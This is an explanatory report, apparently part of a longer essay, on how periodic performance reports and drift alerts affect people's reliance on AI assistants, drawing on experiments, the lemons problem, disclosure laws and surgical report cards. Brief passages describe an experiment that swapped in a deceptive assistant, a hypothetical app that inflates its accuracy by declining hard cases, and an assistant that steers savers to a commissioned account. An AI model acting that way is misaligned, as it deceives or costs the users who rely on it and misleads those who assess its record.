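| 11–20 | 80% | 69.6% |
| 21–25 | 20% | 20.8% |
| 26–30 | 20% | 32.8% |

The moves people chose before seeing the AI's suggestion showed no comparable change, so the bad suggestions probably caused most of the decline. Participants then recovered slightly. Of the 48 participants whose earlier results were good enough for a meaningful comparison, only 8% returned to at least 90% of their earlier level in the last five puzzles. Even the average improvement may overstate how much people learned. Only about two of the last ten suggestions were good, and if more of those came in the final five puzzles, results would have improved even without learning.

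These participants received feedback after every move and still lost most of their performance, so a monthly report would have come far too late. A running total designed to detect such a collapse could have warned them sooner. For example, it could add 1 point for each bad suggestion, subtract 1 for each good one, never fall below zero, and trigger an alert at 5. At 80% accuracy, it would give a false alarm about once in 2,300 cases. If accuracy fell to 20%, it would trigger after about eight cases on average. That is still too late for the five puzzles on which people did worst, so a provider would need to combine results from many users to warn them in time. The experiment included no alerts, so the reanalysis can't show whether people would have acted on one.

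A fall of 60 points is also much easier to notice than most declines. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, an aid's reliability changed by 10 points after every 50 trials, rising from 50% to 100% for one group and falling from 100% to 50% for the other. The 80 participants learned the correct answer after each trial, but their trust did not follow these changes. Those who started with the reliable aid trusted it more throughout. Their results fell as the aid got worse, which suggests that they kept relying on it.

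In *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024) examined how 240 students updated their estimates of the reliability of an aid that helped them classify ships. The researchers did not tell the students when its reliability changed, but showed them the correct answer each time. The students' estimates lagged behind the changes and reacted strongly to the latest result. The model that fitted best overall combines a slow estimate, which moves 1% to 4% of the way towards each new outcome, with a fast one that takes over when the two differ by enough. At 3% per outcome, the slow estimate would take 40 cases to cover about 70% of the distance to a new level.

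Some students seem not to have adjusted at all. In one group, the aid's reliability fell from 90% to 70% for 40 cases before recovering. Among students in this group whose estimates clearly fitted one model better than the others, 47% fitted a model with no learning.

People who can't check an answer are even less likely to notice a fault. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), researchers replaced a helpful assistant with a deceptive one without telling participants. Accuracy fell to about 20% on questions about parts of a video that participants hadn't watched.

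### Alerts or scheduled reports

Declines in performance are common enough for a provider to plan for them. In *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, five radiology societies advise users to expect an AI model to become less accurate over time even if the model itself doesn't change, for example because hospitals replace equipment or see different patients.

An alert based on the bookkeeper's own cases would take nearly four months on average to detect a fall from 80% to 70%. If the provider checks 5,000 answers a month across all its customers, the same running total would detect it in just over a day on average. But a combined alert may result from a fault that doesn't affect her invoices, and the provider may miss a fault that affects only a few customers. Keeping separate totals for common types of invoice would reduce both problems, though each extra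 total can also raise false alarms.

Speed also depends on when the correct answers arrive. If they take months, the provider can watch for unusual outputs in the meantime. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* reports a feasibility study of CUSUM charts that track how often chest X-ray software reports each finding. A sudden rise could mean that the software has started reporting disease where there is none, but it could also mean that more patients are ill. The charts adjusted only for age and sex. When a chart raises an alert, the provider should therefore tell users that something has changed and that nobody yet knows whether accuracy has fallen.

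Feng and colleagues recommend investigating the cause after an alarm before deciding what to correct. If errors could be costly, the provider should warn users while it investigates. For example, it could write to the bookkeeper, "Errors on foreign invoices have risen since Tuesday. Work these out yourself until we write again." The bookkeeper can act on this message even though the provider doesn't yet know the cause.

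The provider also has to write again once it has fixed the fault. *Human Behavioral Response to Fluctuating Automation Reliability* (Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues) found that a period of low reliability lowered people's later estimates of an aid's reliability even after the aid had recovered. A second message with results from after the repair might help correct this, but the experiment did not test one.

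Scheduled reports remain useful alongside alerts. If the bookkeeper gets no alerts, she can't tell whether the assistant is working well or the provider has stopped checking. She also needs to know that the assistant is weak on foreign invoices, and that weakness would never trigger an alert if it had been there from the start. A quarterly report plus alerts based on all customers' cases would probably serve her better than a monthly report alone.

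### Evidence from longer use

No trial appears to have isolated the effect of periodic performance reports on how people rely on AI. The case for them rests on statistical reasoning and on experiments with other kinds of feedback, whose results are not very encouraging. *Engaging with AI* (2025) tested a display of an AI's past performance. People did not get better at following right advice and rejecting wrong advice. They did slightly worse, though the difference was not statistically significant. *Improving AI supported decision making*, a doctoral thesis, reports that three interventions with different types of feedback failed to improve people's judgment of when to use an algorithm's advice.

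Studies of longer use have looked at other questions. *Missing Pieces* (2024) tested different ways of showing uncertainty in a scheduling aid that gig drivers used on seven days within a two-week period. Its length makes it more realistic than a single-session study, but uncertainty about a future schedule is different from a record of past results. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) cites a field study by Kahr and colleagues in which logistics professionals came to trust an AI system over time, although they recognized its imperfections. The researchers concluded that long-term trust depended partly on transparency and consistency as well as performance.

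Clinicians interviewed for *Radiology artificial intelligence for prioritized imaging and diagnosis of lung cancer* wanted performance figures to be clear and easy to find, as did members of the public. In *Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage*, a doctor who had heard in a briefing that an AI tool's sensitivity was high said this gave her "mental reassurance" when the tool reported a normal X-ray. That reassurance helps only while the figure remains accurate, and the interview can't show whether her decisions improved. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of earlier studies, lists performance feedback among the influences on whether clinicians' trust matched an AI's competence. It also lists others, such as explanations and confidence scores, so it doesn't isolate the effect of feedback.

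Laboratory feedback is also hard to miss. The chess players saw the result of each move before going on to the next puzzle, but a bookkeeper can delete a monthly email unread or forget it by the time a difficult invoice arrives. A trial of periodic reports would therefore have to record who opened them and what people remembered a few weeks later.

A year-long trial of periodic reports could randomly assign customers to receive a correctness report, a usage summary of the same length or nothing. The researchers would compare everyone assigned to each group, including those who never opened the email, because people who choose to read a report may already be more careful. They would need to count how often users followed right advice and how often they followed wrong advice. They would also need to include some customers whose assistant got worse during the year, because a report that only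 increases reliance could look successful until the assistant gets worse.

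## Who produces the reports, and what a good record cannot show

Four parties can report on how well an AI system performs: the provider that makes it, the deployer (an organisation that uses it in its work, such as a bank), an independent evaluator, and the users. They hold different data, and some gain more than others from a favourable report.

| Who reports | Data they hold | What they gain from a good figure |
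|---|---|---|
| Provider | Requests, answers and the version that produced them, but seldom what happened afterwards | More customers |
| Deployer | Outcomes in its own records, such as repaid loans, and how often staff overrode the system | A justification for buying the system |
| Independent evaluator | Several systems' answers to the same test cases, but seldom real requests | Little, unless a provider pays for the work or controls access |
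| Users | Whether the advice helped them, in the cases they remember | Little beyond feeling that they chose well |

The provider of a bank's AI model doesn't know which borrowers repaid, and the bank may not know that the provider changed the model in March. They could produce a better report together if the provider drew a random sample of predictions, the bank added the outcomes, and an evaluator checked the sample and the counting.

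Users can also notice a decline that a provider's tests miss. In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained that the answers had become worse. That September, Anthropic published *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which attributed the decline to three faults in the infrastructure that runs the models. One fault sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first and 16% in the worst hour. Anthropic wrote that its evaluations had not captured the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Its privacy rules had also limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed to examine.

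Such a fault could be hard to see in an average. If accuracy fell by 20 percentage points on 0.8% of requests, overall accuracy would fall by less than 0.2 points, and a provider would need hundreds of thousands of scored answers to detect that. But a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again, so some people had a much worse month than the average would show. The postmortem is unusually open about a failure, but while it gives the share of requests affected, it doesn't give how much less accurate the answers were. Users also had to take Anthropic's word that it never lowers quality because of high demand.

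### A market for lemons

Sellers usually know more about a product than buyers do. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used second-hand cars to show how this can drive good products out of the market. Suppose half the plant apps are good and half are bad. A good app is worth £10 a month to a user and costs £8 to provide, while a bad one is worth £2 and costs £1. A user who can't tell them apart will pay at most the average value, £6. The providers of good apps then lose money and leave, and only the bad apps, or "lemons", remain.

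Performance reports could prevent this. If providers could prove their accuracy at no cost, the best one would publish its figure. The second best would then publish too, to avoid being mistaken for a worse one, and so on until only the worst had not published. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) notes that this process is often incomplete in practice. Sellers disclose selectively, delay or bury bad news, or make the information needlessly complicated. For example, sellers of good products tend to publish nutrition labels voluntarily, while sellers of bad ones often don't.

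Erlei and colleagues tested what people do with an honest but incomplete figure. Their 330 participants judged ten skin marks, ten loan applications and ten hotel reviews. For each case they could decide themselves or hand the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems, and they then learned whether it was right. Good systems were right 90% of the time, and bad ones, called lemons, 15%. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons. The researchers replaced all ten after every case, so nobody could find a good one and stick with it.

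Some groups saw only the systems' names. Others saw a label with each system's accuracy on a test, which was about 90% for every good system and for a third of the lemons. The other lemons had labels of about 65%, so a low label always identified a lemon, but a high one didn't guarantee a good system. The table shows how often people who handed over a decision chose a lemon. The fourth column gives the calculated rate for someone picking at random among the systems with high labels.

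| Lemons among the ten systems | Chose a lemon, no labels | Chose a lemon, with labels | Expected from following the labels | Extra right answers per ten cases with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32% | 6% | 13% | 1.2 |
| 6 | 57% | 35% | 33% | 0.8 |
| 9 | 92% | 85% | 75% | 0.3 (not significant) |

The labels had no detectable effect on how often people handed over decisions, but they improved the results because people chose better systems. An accuracy figure may therefore be more useful for choosing a system than for deciding whether to accept a particular answer, since a single overall figure distinguishes one system from another.

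Erlei and colleagues report that people with labels still chose lemons about 15 percentage points too often when there were six lemons and 55 points too often when there were nine, and suggest that the labels may have become harder to use. These gaps look far too large. With nine lemons, three of the four systems with a high label are lemons, so even someone who followed the labels perfectly would choose a lemon 75% of the time. Compared with perfect use of the labels, people were about 2 points off with six lemons and 10 points off with nine. The main problem was that a high label had become weak evidence. With nine lemons, a system with a high label would be right only about 34% of the time, and people would have done better to decide for themselves.

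Another 30 people faced nine lemons but also saw the quality of each system's training data, which identified the good system with certainty. They got about three more answers right per ten cases than people who saw only names. Yet they handed over only 58% of their decisions, and so missed about five right answers out of 30. The researchers suggest that overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and distrust of AI may explain this, but did not test these explanations.

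Sellers in the experiment could not influence the labels, but a real provider can choose which test to publish or tune its system to that test. Erlei and colleagues therefore recommend standard formats that sellers can't easily manipulate.

### What the law requires, and for whom

Several laws require information about an AI system's performance, but the person who relies on its answers is seldom the intended recipient.

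| Rule | Information | Main recipient | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 15 | Tested accuracy of high-risk systems | Deployer | Applies from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system |
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Data on performance in use | The provider itself, with a monitoring plan in the documentation kept for regulators | Same dates |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 15 | Accuracy and possible error rate of automated moderation | The public | Reports at least once a year since February 2024 |
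| US certification rules for health software | How developers designed and tested predictive tools | Clinicians and the organisations they work for | Ends on 28 December 2026 |

The AI Act's duties cover high-risk systems, such as those that assess loan applicants. Article 13, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires the provider to include in the instructions for use the level of accuracy that the deployer can expect, any known circumstances that may change it and, when appropriate, the system's performance for specific groups of people. Article 15 requires the provider to declare the accuracy metrics too. It also requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and methods of measurement, but does not fix a metric for every system.

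A bank that buys such a system will therefore receive a stated accuracy figure, but Article 13 does not itself require the bank to show the figure to its loan officers.

Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime after sale. Deployers may supply some of this data. According to *Recital 155*, the purpose is to help providers improve their systems and correct problems in time. Providers will therefore have to gather much of the data that a good periodic report needs, but neither article requires them to send users such a report.

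The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed these duties, which were due to start in August 2026 and August 2027. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists start dates of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a template, by 2 September 2027.

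Article 15 of the Digital Services Act already requires online services to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of automated content moderation, though most small firms are exempt. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) point out that the Act doesn't specify the ground truth or the data set for measuring these. They also warn that plain accuracy is unsuitable when one kind of case is rare, as cancer was among the skin marks.

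The choice of denominator can matter just as much. Suppose a platform's software removes 1,000 posts by different authors, 50 authors appeal, and human reviewers restore 30 posts. The platform could report an error rate of 3% (30 of 1,000 removals) or 60% (30 of 50 appeals). The 3% figure is accurate only if every removal without an appeal was right, and the 60% figure covers only the removals that authors chose to appeal. Neither includes illegal posts that the software missed. DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* argues that counts of what an automated system did can never show how often it was wrong, because somebody has to judge the decisions. A platform could have people review a random sample of removed and untouched posts.

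Critics have long said that platforms' transparency reports serve public relations more than accountability. HIIG, a German research institute, found that the reports often give figures for decisions, complaints and deletions without relating them to one another. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) has since introduced common templates, which should make reports easier to compare but can't ensure that the counts are correct. Zornetta (2026) has more hope that the independent audits required by Article 37 of the Digital Services Act will do that.

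The American rules came closest to getting information to the user. An earlier rule, HTI-1, covered AI tools supplied with certified health software. *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency*, from Health IT Answers, explains that the rule was meant to give clinicians a consistent set of basic information for assessing the algorithms they used. Its successor, HTI-5, published on 28 October 2026, removes this "model card" requirement. *HTI-5 Final Rule*, from ONC, the federal office responsible, presents the change as a way to cut developers' costs and support innovation.

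TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the American Hospital Association opposed removing the requirement to provide this information. According to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026), many of the capabilities the rule no longer requires will probably depend on contracts and market pressure. A large hospital group can probably insist on performance figures in its contract, but a small clinic may have to accept what the developer offers. Developers may have other legal duties, for example under Food and Drug Administration rules or anti-discrimination laws.

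### When a report changes what it measures

A provider can improve its record without improving its system by avoiding difficult cases. The best-known evidence comes from heart surgery, where New York and Pennsylvania published report cards on death rates after bypass operations in the early 1990s. A surgeon who operates on 90 ordinary patients, of whom 2% die, and 10 very sick ones, of whom 20% die, has an overall death rate of 3.8%. If she turns the 10 away, her rate falls to 2%, although she operates no better and the sickest patients lose an operation that might have saved them.

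The report cards adjusted for how ill patients were, which should reduce this temptation. But an adjustment can use only what the records contain, so a surgeon who can see that a patient is frailer than the file suggests still has a reason to refuse to operate.

Dranove, Kessler, McClellan and Satterthwaite (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, examined whether this happened by comparing elderly patients in the two states with those elsewhere, before and after the report cards appeared. They also followed heart attack patients, whether or not they had surgery, to include those whom surgeons turned away. They found that surgeons and hospitals had shifted surgery towards healthier patients. Costs rose and health outcomes worsened overall, especially for sicker patients.

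The same study also found that patients and hospitals became better matched. Its negative conclusion applies only to the short run and to one design of report card. Other kinds of public reporting have worked better. Erlei and colleagues cite research in which prominent hygiene grades improved restaurants' practices and drew customers to the cleaner ones. This may be partly because restaurants have less opportunity than hospitals to raise their grades by choosing whom they serve.

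AI providers can choose their cases much as surgeons can. The plant app was right on 95% of plants in flower and half of the seedlings. If it declined to name seedlings, its accuracy would rise from 80% to 95%. That might help users who are better at seedlings than the app, but hurt those who can only guess. The provider should therefore report how many requests the app declined. To find out whether the change helped, the provider would have to follow everyone who asked for a name, including those who didn't get one.

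### Rare mistakes and new conditions

Suppose two mushroom apps are each right on 990 of 1,000 photographs, so 99% is a truthful accuracy figure for both. All ten of the first app's mistakes confuse one harmless species with another, but one of the second app's mistakes is to call a death cap edible, which could kill someone.

A report should count such errors separately, but a count of zero can be misleading too. If severe errors occur at a rate of p, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an approximate upper limit for the rate:

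p ≈ 3/n

After 600 checked answers with no severe error, the true rate of severe errors could still be as high as 1 in 200. It would take about 30,000 checked answers with no severe error to show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. No single user will collect that many, and few deployers will.

A provider can learn more from fewer cases by deliberately testing dangerous ones. If the app never calls a death cap edible in 500 varied photographs of them, it probably makes that mistake with fewer than 0.6% of death caps. If one request in 1,000 shows a death cap, the mistake affects fewer than 6 requests in a million. The provider would need about 500,000 randomly chosen requests without this mistake to establish the same limit. The calculation assumes that the test photographs resemble the ones users take, and it covers only a danger that somebody thought to test.

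A good record can also lead people to use a system for tasks the record doesn't cover. People who have seen an app name garden flowers correctly all summer may start to use it for mushrooms in autumn. The app hasn't changed and its record is accurate, but the record doesn't measure how well the app identifies mushrooms. Providers should state which uses a record covers, and warn users when they ask for something outside those uses.

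### Competence and interests

An AI system can be accurate and still serve someone other than its user. Suppose an assistant helps people choose a savings account and quotes every interest rate correctly. It recommends an account that pays 4% because the bank pays the assistant's provider a commission, although an equally suitable account pays 4.5%. A saver with £10,000 would lose about £50 a year, but a report on the accuracy of the quoted rates would still show 100%.

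A good performance record is not enough to justify trust in an AI assistant, according to *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024). Someone who merely relies on a system predicts its behaviour from its past performance and need not consider motives. Trust also involves expectations about whether the other party means well or will keep its commitments. It is therefore justified only if there is good reason to believe both that the assistant is competent and that its aims are compatible with the user's. The same applies to the company behind the assistant, whose commercial interests may conflict with the user's.

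Some philosophers object that software has no motives, so trusting it is a category error. Manzini and colleagues reply that people can still trust the developers, and that many users feel they have a trusting relationship with an assistant anyway. The savings example holds whoever is right, because the bad recommendation leaves the user worse off whether it comes from a motive in the software or from a contract the developer signed.

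A record can reveal some conflicts of interest if it measures their effect on the advice. An evaluator could check whether the assistant recommended the best account for each saver's stated needs less often when a commission was at stake. The provider has little reason to publish such a figure, and it profits if savers take the accurate interest rates as evidence of honest advice. In the adviser experiments, a record of helpful answers did make a later false one more persuasive.

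Past results also can't show how a provider will behave once its incentives change. An assistant's record from before it took commissions, however good, can't show how it will behave afterwards. Manzini and colleagues therefore also look for evidence in how the assistant is designed, how the company is run, and how outsiders oversee both. Patients rely on doctors they have never met partly because professional rules and licensing limit what those doctors may do. For the savings assistant, the equivalent might be a ban on undisclosed commissions, with an auditor who can inspect the contracts.
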